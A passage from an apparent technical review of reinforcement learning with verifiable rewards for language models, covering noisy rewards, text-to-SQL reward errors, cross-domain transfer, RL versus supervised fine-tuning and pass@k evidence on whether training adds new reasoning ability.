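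Gupta and Joshi collected other experiments in which models also learned despite many wrong rewards. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Reversed rewards push the model toward wrong answers, but the correct rewards on the other 60% of questions outweigh them. At 50%, the two effects cancel, and the model failed to learn.

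But the same survey includes much larger losses. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the checker's Youden's index was still 0.4. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Zhu and Kang found that wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes reduced its average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

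Several differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict. Wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes cause systematic errors, because they reward answers the model already tends to give. The theory of Rad and colleagues also assumes unlimited training, while real runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning means a lower final score. With a Youden's index of 0.3, their model ended at 14.6% to 16.0%, compared with 20.8% without noise. A penalty for moving away from a reference model can make the loss permanent, because training settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty, and noise weakens that effect.

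The type of error also matters. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added errors to the rewards used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. A 10% false negative rate lowered the average from 48.4% to 47.8%, and a 10% false positive rate lowered it to 46.8%. With random errors at about this rate, models that otherwise learn well typically seem to lose one or two percentage points. There is no similar estimate for systematic errors, because the damage depends on whether the model finds them.

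Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model. Some Qwen models improve even with deliberately wrong rewards, as "Wrong rewards that still raise scores" describes, so Qwen's tolerance for noise may not be typical.

If developers know f and m, they can correct for random errors. Replacing each reward r with

$$\frac{r-f}{1-f-m}$$

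makes the expected reward equal to the true pass rate. However, GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels this correction completely when f and m are the same for every sample. Methods of this kind therefore apply a correction after that step. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward, but one such method failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references even when it was given the true error rates.

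### Text-to-SQL: matching output without matching meaning

In text-to-SQL, a model translates a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for databases. Developers usually give a reward of 1 if the query returns the same result as a reference query on an example database, which is equivalent to checking a program with a single test.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, describe a project by the University of Illinois and the AI company Thinking Machines. One of their examples asks how much a customer spends on book orders on average. The reference query adds up each order and averages the totals. A wrong query averages the prices of individual items instead. With made-up prices, the difference looks like this:

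| Orders in the database | Average order total | Average item price |
|---|---|---|
| A $10 book, and separately a $20 book | $15 | $15 |
| A $10 book, and separately a $20 and a $30 book together | $30 | $20 |

In the training database, each of the customer's orders contained only one item, as in the first row, so the wrong query earned the full reward.

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a technical report, measures how often this happened in a 300-step trial with Kimi-K2.6, the open-weight model that the team trained. The team used VeriEQL, a program that looks for small databases on which two queries give different results. On average, VeriEQL showed that 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference, and the share didn't fall as the model improved. The team calls this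 share the false positive rate, but it differs from f, the share of wrong queries that earn a reward. If 75% of all queries had earned a reward and no correct query had been rejected, f would have been about 50%.

Many reference queries were also wrong. Experts checked about 2,500 examples from the training set of BIRD, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark, and found errors in 52% of the reference queries, 26% of the questions and 18% of the accompanying background notes. At least one error appeared in 61% of the examples. In one, the question was about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but the reference query counted those with more than 10. A language model helped with the search, and 91% of the errors it reported were real, but it found only a quarter of all the errors.

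The team then changed the reward as well as the data. A query that returned the wrong result still earned 0. One that returned the right result earned 1, or 0.8 if VeriEQL showed that it was not equivalent to the reference query. The penalty was small because VeriEQL doesn't support every kind of query and sometimes runs out of time. The model also lost 0.1 if it failed to turn the background notes into explicit requirements and check its query against them. In a small trial, the share of failures caused by ignoring the notes fell from 8 of 33 to 1 of 23.

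A penalty of 0.2 can have a large effect in GRPO. If four queries earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, the last one gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had earned 0. But if they earn 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, the query that earned 0.8 is above the average of 0.45, so training still reinforces it. The penalty therefore works best once the model usually returns the right result.

The team tested Kimi-K2.6 on two corrected versions of a 498-question BIRD test set. One version corrects only the reference queries, and the other also corrects the questions and notes. The changes from the base model were:

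| Training data | Reward | Corrected queries only | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reshaped | −7.0 points | −5.0 points |
| Corrected | Matching results only | +7.2 points | +5.0 points |
| Corrected | Reshaped | +10.0 points | +8.8 points |

Training on the original data made the model worse, even with the better reward and 3.8 times as many examples. The model had learned the mistakes in the references. For example, many references failed to remove duplicate rows when counting, and a model trained on the original data handled duplicates correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems where duplicates mattered. With the corrected data and the reshaped reward, accuracy reached 91.4% on the first test and 93.8% on the second.

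Members of the same team also helped correct the test sets, so some of the gain may come from learning the correctors' conventions, such as how to handle ties and missing values. That can't be the whole explanation, because the corrected data also helped on Spider2, a benchmark from a different group. In a separate comparison without the reshaped reward, a Qwen model trained on the corrected data scored 12 to 14 points higher on two versions of Spider2 than one trained on the original data.

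The claim to have passed human accuracy is weaker. The model scored 92.97% on the first test by choosing the most common result among 16 queries, while people scored 92.96% on a different BIRD test set. The model's 95% confidence interval runs from 90.4% to 94.9%. The team judged that 69% of the questions the model still got wrong with this method were ambiguous, with the model's query fitting one valid reading and the reference query fitting another.

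## Which gains carry over from one kind of task to another

Direct improvement is a gain on new problems of the kind used in training, such as the text-to-SQL gains on Spider2 after training on other SQL problems. Transfer is a gain on a kind of task that does not appear in the training problems, such as a better score on Python programming after training only on mathematics. Published estimates of transfer range from below zero to more than the direct improvement, and much of this spread comes from differences in the tasks and base models that researchers chose.

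### Six domains tested against one another

Cheng and colleagues measured both kinds of gain with Guru, their set of problems from six domains. They took 3,000 problems from each domain and used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each set. They trained a seventh copy on all 18,000 problems. They tested every copy on 13 benchmarks covering all six domains, then repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-32B.

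In Guru's simulation problems, the model must predict a Python program's output, or find an input that would produce a given output, without running the program. In table problems, it answers questions about data in tables. Logic problems include ordering puzzles, coloured-grid puzzles and zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives where and owns what.

The table shows average gains in percentage points. "Other data" is the average of five runs, each trained on one of the other domains.

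| Domain tested | 7B, own data | 7B, other data | 32B, own data | 32B, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 10.6 | 27.9 | 24.4 |
| Code | 9.3 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Science | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Logic | 25.4 | 2.5 | 27.4 | 5.1 |
| Simulation | 8.0 | 1.5 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Tables | 23.2 | 4.3 | 22.3 | 9.4 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that mathematics, code and science benefit from training on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables need their own data. This holds if transfer is measured as a share of the gain from a domain's own data. On the 7B model, training on other domains gave mathematics 62% of that gain, but gave logic only 10%. Measured in points, though, tables gained as much from other domains as code did. This is hard to see in the published heatmaps because the colours are scaled separately for each column, so a gain of four points looks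 large for code, where the best gain was under 10, and small for tables, where it was 23.

Scores on individual benchmarks show the contrast more sharply. These are for the 7B model:

| Benchmark | Before | Own data | Range for the other five domains | All six domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 57.0% | 74.6% | 65.0–78.8% | 77.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.0% | 16.7% | 7.9–17.1% | 21.2% |
| HumanEval | 72.6% | 84.1% | 72.6–82.9% | 84.1% |
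| LiveCodeBench | 10.8% | 18.6% | 11.8–14.3% | 19.7% |
| SuperGPQA (science) | 24.8% | 28.5% | 30.0–32.5% | 33.0% |
| Zebra puzzles | 4.1% | 42.2% | 4.1–4.7% | 39.8% |
| CodeI/O (simulation) | 8.0% | 16.0% | 8.0–10.5% | 15.5% |
| HiTab (tables) | 49.0% | 78.5% | 49.0–57.5% | 76.5% |

Zebra puzzles are the clearest case of gains not carrying over from other domains. Training on logic raised the score tenfold, while training on anything else barely changed it. On SuperGPQA, the science benchmark, training on science data helped less than training on data from any other domain. SuperGPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, but the science training set contained none, so even the model trained on science had to adapt to a new kind of question.

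Many of these differences are too small to distinguish from noise. Several benchmarks had only 200 questions, and the model answered each one once, so a score of 30% has a standard error of about 3 points. The researchers also chose which checkpoint to report by its average score on the same 13 benchmarks, which favours checkpoints that happened to do well outside the trained domain.

Easier benchmarks gained more points from transfer than harder ones. Training on other domains raised MATH-500 by 13.7 points on average but AIME by 6.9, and HumanEval by 4.8 but LiveCodeBench by 2.0. Low starting scores account for some of this, since the odds of success rose more on AIME (2.6-fold) than on MATH-500 (1.8-fold). On code, the odds still rose slightly more on the easier test. The difficulty of the training data also matters, since keeping only harder mathematics problems hurt transfer to HumanEval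 (see "How the choice of benchmarks changes the ranking of methods").

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains. In single-domain training, answers grew longer on mathematics and science, shrank on code, logic and tables, and stayed about the same length on simulation. Yet logic and tables had some of the largest direct gains. When a model trained on all six domains, logic answers first grew and then shrank, while table answers still became shorter.

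### Is familiarity from pretraining the reason?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 saw a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, and much less of the other three domains. Reinforcement learning on almost any task could then bring out skills the model already had, while unfamiliar tasks would need direct training. They inferred this from the pattern of gains and did not measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained. On their project page, they describe the pattern only as "possibly due to" exposure, and they left the explanation out of the published version's abstract.

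The domains also differ in other ways that could affect transfer:

| Domain | Where the answer goes | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | In a box | Rules and algebra software |
| Code | In a program | Runs up to eight tests |
| Science | In a box | A small language model compares it with the reference |
| Logic | Between answer tags | Every element must match |
| Simulation | In a JSON block | Exact match |
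| Tables | In a box | The same program as for mathematics |

Difficulty explains only some of the pattern, since zebra puzzles and CodeI/O both started below 10%. But HiTab started at 49%, not far below MATH-500, and gained only 4.5 points on average from other domains. AIME started at 5%, about as low as zebra puzzles, and gained up to 12 points.

Neither answer format nor verifier type predicts transfer well. Mathematics and table tasks have the same answer format and verifier type, yet training on mathematics raised the table benchmarks by only 2.7 points on average. Training on simulation tasks, which differ from mathematics in both respects, raised the mathematics benchmarks by 13.4 points.

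Even so, part of the gain on mathematics may come from learning to answer in a readable form. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B scored 46.9% on MATH-500, 10 points below the smaller 7B model. Training on any domain raised the 32B model's score to between 74% and 81%. Its low initial score was probably due to how it presented its answers rather than to poor mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues took three precautions against this problem:

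- They trained every model until its validation score levelled off, so that it had time to learn to follow the instructions.
- They used two model sizes, expecting the larger model to follow instructions better from the start.
- They gave every run the same system prompt, and their rewards did not depend on special reasoning tags.

These precautions make the trained models comparable with one another, but they don't correct a base score that is too low, and every gain depends on that score.

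Gains also depend on how closely the training data match the test data. Guru's table training problems come from the training portions of the same two datasets that supply its table benchmarks, so a model can learn those datasets' conventions as well as how to solve table problems. This increases the gain from training on a domain's own data and makes transfer from other domains look small by comparison.

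A direct test would vary how much of a domain a model sees in pretraining and then run the same reinforcement learning each time. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran a similar test with tiny models and found that rarely seen behaviours were harder to reinforce, but they did not compare domains.

### Medicine, law and finance

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains carry over to tasks that depend more on knowledge. They first took 18 published models that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning and compared each with its base model on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other domains.

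Two models account for all of that average rise. Their scores on the Python tasks in MBPP rose from 0.5% to 76.8% and from 5.0% to 81.7% after training. Without these two, the average change is −0.2 points in trained domains and −3.7 points elsewhere. The 18 models also differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the domain.

Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 code problems and one on 40,000 questions from other subjects.

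The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 points overall on everything else. It still improved on 8 of the 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, including most of the code tests. Its score fell by more than 0.3 points on only two: FinBench, a financial test (−7.3), and MedQA, a medical one (−2.8).

Results varied even within a domain. Training on code raised the model's score on BigCodeBench from 11.2% to 25.3% but lowered its score on HumanEval from 65.2% to 53.0%. Training on other subjects improved the model's mathematics but made it worse, on average, at the medical, legal and financial tests, although its reward during training rose by 71%. "Knowledge" seems to be so broad a category that practice on some of its questions doesn't prepare a model for the rest.

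The researchers attribute transfer to similar patterns of reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 tasks and GPT-4o label each step of Claude's reasoning as planning, calculating, checking and so on. The mix of steps differed least between mathematics and code (a divergence of 0.18), more between mathematics and knowledge questions (0.29), and most between code and knowledge questions (0.69). This fits the transfer between mathematics and code. But this divergence is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on knowledge questions helped mathematics when training on mathematics did not help knowledge questions.

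Changing the base model changed the result outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. Hu and colleagues count this as the same weak transfer, because the gap is again about 5 points. But for someone deciding whether to use the trained model, a small gain elsewhere is quite different from a small loss.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

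RLVR and preference training usually differ in both their prompts and their rewards, so a comparison between them can't show which difference matters. Yin and colleagues varied prompts and rewards separately on Qwen3-4B-Base. Every run used 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm, a form of proximal policy optimization. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many fields, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model that had no access to reference answers.

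AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation. Each score is roughly the share of a model's answers that a judge model rates above those of a fixed baseline model.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME, 2024–2026 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
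| Web questions, verifier | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Chat training nearly matched mathematics RLVR on MATH-500 and HumanEval, and trailed it by 2.6 points on AIME. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may reflect some aspects of correctness. With only 1,000 chat prompts, the model reached 76.4% on MATH-500 and 83.5% on HumanEval.

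Conversation was different, because verifier training improved scores a lot but they levelled off far below those from chat training. General-Reasoner-4B, a published model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, did no better, scoring 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. The reward model was not enough by itself either, since it added only 4.4 points over the verifier on mathematics prompts. Answers to a competition problem can't differ much in the qualities that people look for in conversation.

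Chat training is closer than mathematics RLVR to direct practice for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, because its reward model and the tests' judge both estimate human preferences. The size of its advantage depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, its lead shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard.

Developers can get gains in both mathematics and chat by training in stages. Mathematics RLVR followed by chat training gave 83.2% on MATH-500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. When chat training came first, the mathematics stage cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2% to 52.2%.

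### Why the studies seem to conflict

Yin and colleagues found that the choice of prompts barely affects gains on checkable tasks, while Cheng and colleagues found that it matters greatly for some of them. Yin and colleagues' checkable tests cover only mathematics, science and Python, domains in which Cheng and colleagues also found substantial transfer. The tests did not include zebra puzzles or tables, where the choice of training data made the biggest difference in Guru.

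The base model matters just as much. All three studies tested a model trained only on mathematics on HumanEval:

| Study | Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 74.4% | 1.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 73.3% | 89.6% | 16.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.2% | 68.9% | 3.7 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 58.5% | 82.9% | 24.4 |
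| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.9% | 87.2% | 54.3 |

The gain that carries over from the same kind of training seems to be either almost nothing or 54 points. Qwen3-8B-Base probably scored low because it had trouble answering in the expected form, not because it was much worse at Python than the 4-billion-parameter version. Training on any kind of prompt can fix that trouble. Yin and colleagues' error analysis showed that most of the gain on MATH-500 did not come from fixing the format, but they did not analyze HumanEval.

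The model in Hu and colleagues' experiment already wrote long solutions and scored 84.2% on MATH-500, so its mathematics training added little even on mathematics. Hu and colleagues also tested it in fields such as medicine and finance, which require facts that practice on mathematics doesn't supply.

Together, the results suggest that general habits, such as finishing an answer and putting it in the right place, transfer easily, as do skills that the base model already nearly has. A procedure for an unfamiliar task, such as solving zebra puzzles, transfers much less. This is an interpretation of three different experiments, and all but one of the models in their main comparisons come from the Qwen family or build on it, so it may not hold for other models.

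### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics tends to damage other abilities more than reinforcement learning does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems with each method. The reinforcement learning run used GRPO to reward correct answers. The supervised run trained the model to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, including the long reasoning in them.

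| Benchmark | Before | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| IFEval | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning did about as well on mathematics, science and planning, and much worse on code and on tasks that need little reasoning. Its score on HaluEval fell to 2.3%, probably because the scoring program could not find an answer in most responses, rather than because the model lost knowledge. HaluEval's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. Yin and colleagues' supervised baseline may have had the same problem. After fine-tuning on 5,000 mathematics solutions, it scored 10.1% on a four-option science test,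 where guessing would score about 25%.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also compares the two methods after training on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning kept a more even mix of skills, while supervised fine-tuning pushed some below their starting level. Reinforcement learning brought only limited gains outside mathematics, so its main advantage there was that it weakened existing skills less.

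One likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples (on-policy training), which are already fairly probable, so the updates change its behaviour less. Imitating another model's solutions can require larger changes, including changes of style unrelated to the problem. Huan and colleagues found that the supervised models' output probabilities had moved much further from the base model's. Their measure of change in the models' internal activity fits this explanation less well, because on tasks that need little reasoning it was almost the same for the two models in the table (36.9 and 38.2), although their scores were far apart.

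The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adds experiments and identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervised learning. If that is right, fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers should preserve most of the same abilities.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Gains may also fail to carry over for agents because a new environment can change what they observe and which actions they can take. *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training carried over well to easier and harder tasks in the same environment but unreliably to new environments. The results varied with how much the background knowledge, observations and available actions had changed. Training in several environments in sequence worked better, improving performance on later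 tasks with little forgetting of earlier ones.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) identifies two properties of training environments that correlate strongly with an agent's performance in other domains: how much information the agent has to process at each step, and how much planning the task requires. The researchers estimated planning from how reachable the goal is and how long the attempts are. Environments differ in many ways at once, so these correlations alone don't establish that giving the agent more information or requiring longer plans would improve transfer.

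## Whether training adds ability or sharpens it

When training on tables or simulation raises a model's mathematics score, the model probably knew most of the mathematics already. Training can sharpen a model by making correct answers that the base model could already produce more likely, or it can add the ability to solve problems that the base model could not. Both raise pass@1, so a higher score alone doesn't show which one happened. Only a new ability should also raise pass@k when k is large, because the base model would already solve the other problems given enough attempts.

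| | pass@1 | pass@k at large k |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | Rises | Stays level, or falls if rare solutions disappear |
| New ability | Rises | Rises |

A claim that training added a new ability holds only for a stated number of samples, because a language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero. A correct answer has a 95% chance of appearing in k samples only if its probability is at least about 3/k, which is 0.3% for 1,000 samples and 0.02% for 16,000. If training raises the pass rate on a problem from 0.01% to 50%, pass@128 rises from about 1% to nearly 100%, which looks like a new ability. But pass@100,000 was already above 99.9% before training, so by that measure the same change looks like sharpening.

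### The case for sharpening

The best-known case for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Yue and colleagues won a best paper runner-up award for it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Trained models beat their base models at small k, but the base models overtake them at large k.
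2. Pass@k at large k shows which problems a model is able to solve.
3. So training has added no new reasoning ability, and has even removed some.

The evidence that base models overtake their trained versions comes mostly from published models that other groups had trained, and each model was sampled 128 to 1,024 times per problem. It covers Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, plus some tests of code and of mathematics problems that include pictures. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

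Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH. In these runs the overtaking is much weaker at first:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
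| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, pass@256 had barely changed on either test. Yue and colleagues also tried five other algorithms, and three of them matched or slightly beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test. All six algorithms slightly beat it on MATH-500. Pass@256 clearly declined only after step 150. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems. The model was increasingly overfitting its 2,000 training problems, which may explain part of the decline.

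### Lucky guesses at large k

The second premise fails if base models solve the extra problems at large k by guessing. Yue and colleagues checked this by hand, reading every solution that reached the right answer on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of samples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

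The standard for a sound solution seems to have been lenient. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions from the base model as examples of correct reasoning. In one, which concerns items owned by 900 residents, the model eventually sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both sums are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the correct answer, 73, through work that a strict grader would reject.

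Code offers a better check, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, although incomplete test suites let some wrong programs through. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in code, so lucky guesses don't explain the whole pattern. In a range of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, with 19 in common.

A high pass@k is also weak evidence that a model is useful to someone without an answer key. For that person, a rise in the pass rate from 0.1% to 50% is as useful as a new ability.

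### From a lower curve to "nothing new"

A fall in pass@k doesn't prove that training added no ability, because pass@k is an average over problems. It can fall even when a model learns to solve some new problems, if the model stops solving a larger number of old ones. Yue and colleagues therefore compared the lists of problems solved before and after training. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems before training and 19 after it, and all 19 were among the original 23. In the range of LiveCodeBench problems they compared, the trained model solved one problem that the original model had not.

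They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_T$ are the probabilities that the base model gives to the answer's $T$ tokens, each given the problem and the preceding tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the base model predicted every token with certainty. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, comparable to that of the answers the base model was most likely to write. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce these lines of reasoning.

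This evidence is weak, partly because it rests on 16 answers to each of two problems. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so it can barely reflect a single decisive step. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million, that token raises the answer's perplexity by only 1.4%. The answer's perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never write it.

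Distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions, offers a more persuasive comparison. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B into which DeepSeek had distilled R1's reasoning, and it beat the base model at every k they tried. Pass@k can therefore detect an expansion in ability when there is one. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same model and dataset. Supervised fine-tuning raised pass@256 on Minerva from 63% to 67%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 55%.

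### Lost diversity

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's samples more alike, which lowers pass@k even if the model has lost no underlying ability. Yue and colleagues tried to correct for this by raising the trained model's temperature until its next-token distribution was as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower randomness explains only part of the difference.

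Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted how many training problems a model had solved at least once as reinforcement learning progressed, and compared this with the number solved by drawing equally many samples from the unchanged base model. The model being trained was ahead at first, but it solved new problems more slowly as training went on and ended up behind the base model.

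Song and colleagues found that the model gave fewer different answers even to problems it had never solved. If training on one problem didn't affect the others, its behaviour on these problems would have stayed the same, because a group with only wrong answers produces no update. Training on the solved problems had taught the model to produce the same answer more often, and this spread to the unsolved problems, where the repeated answers were wrong.

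The size of the loss depends on the training method. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GRPO, one that rewarded answers that had rarely appeared before and penalised overused ones, and another that penalised repeats within a batch. Both beat plain GRPO on nearly all measures from pass@1 to pass@32. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, increasing the samples per problem from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k at large k. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve variety. The narrowing is therefore partly a side effect of common training settings and doesn't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

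### Longer training

One reply is that most runs are too short to produce anything new. ProRL, a 2025 project by Nvidia researchers, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for much longer than usual. It used dynamic sampling and a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and periodically reset the reference. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, ProRL produced reasoning strategies that the base model didn't reach even with extensive sampling, particularly in areas where the base model was weak.

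Wu, Xuan and colleagues then tested two released ProRL models with up to 16,384 samples per problem. Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on this less favourable follow-up. The table counts problems by whether a model solved them at least once, and includes two other trained models for comparison:

| Trained model and test | Solved before and after | Only after | Only before | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
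| ProRL, second version, mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| ProRL, second version, other tasks | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B, all tasks | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| OLMo-2-1B, mathematics | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The second ProRL model could solve 48 new problems but could no longer solve 175 others. Its single-try accuracy still rose a great deal. The first version averaged 65% on five mathematics tests, compared with 55% for the base model.

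Losses outnumber gains by too much for chance to explain, but lucky guesses probably inflate the number of losses. On AIME, 8,192 random guesses would include the right number more than 99.9% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but the base model's wrong answers were more varied than ProRL's, which gave it more chances to hit the right number by accident. On AIME 2024, the spread of the base model's answers was equivalent to about nine equally common answers per problem, compared with between three and four for ProRL. The base model's lead on AIME 2024 at 8,192 samples, 93.3% to 83.3%, is a difference of only three problems.

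The gains were concentrated in a few puzzle tasks, such as colouring the points of a graph so that connected points have different colours. Wu, Xuan and colleagues attribute the gains to two weaknesses in the base model. In some tasks it could already do the separate steps but rarely combined them correctly. In others, including one about dice, it often failed to give its answer in the required format. Learning the format raises pass@k without adding reasoning ability. Learning to combine known steps is closer to what most people would call a new skill, although Wu, Xuan and colleagues count it as amplifying what the model already had.

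### Less familiar tasks and larger models

Cheng and colleagues found that the crossing depends on the task and the size of the model. They plotted pass@k for the models they had trained on all of Guru:

| Test | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | The base model catches up at k = 64 | The trained model stays ahead throughout |
| Zebra puzzles | The trained model rises above the base model, then levels off at about k = 32 | The trained model rises above the base model and is still improving at the largest k |

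The zebra puzzle result fits the transfer experiments, in which training on other domains left the score near 4%. If the model had lacked only general habits, such as finishing an answer, training on mathematics or tables should have helped too. But zebra puzzles also have their own answer format, which only the puzzle data could teach, so learning the format may explain some of the rise.

Cheng and colleagues also warn that the curves depend on the sampling settings. Their standard test used a top-p of 0.7, and raising top-p or the temperature improved the trained model's pass@k at large k. The point where two curves cross therefore depends partly on the test settings and isn't a precise measure of a model's limits.

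### An experiment with known pretraining data

Published language models learn from enormous, mostly undisclosed collections of text, so nobody can say exactly which tasks a base model has already been trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models (100 million parameters each) from scratch on program-generated arithmetic stories.

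Each story starts as a graph of quantities that depend on one another. A template then turns the graph into text about a zoo, a school or a film festival. A very short example would be "There are 12 lions and 5 more elephants than lions. How many animals are there?" The researchers control the difficulty by changing the number of operations, and they can present the same underlying problem in different settings.

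A program reconstructed the graph from the model's written solution and marked an answer correct only if every required step used the right quantities and gave the right value. This largely rules out lucky guesses, even at k = 128.

The experiment on difficulty went as follows:

1. Pretrain a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations.
2. Train copies of it with GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10 operations (8–10 according to the paper's list of training data), 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20.
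3. Test every copy on problems with 2–10, 11–14 and 15–20 operations.

| Test problems | Base model's pass@128 | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Close to 100% | Pass@1 rose, but pass@128 did not, whichever range the model trained on |
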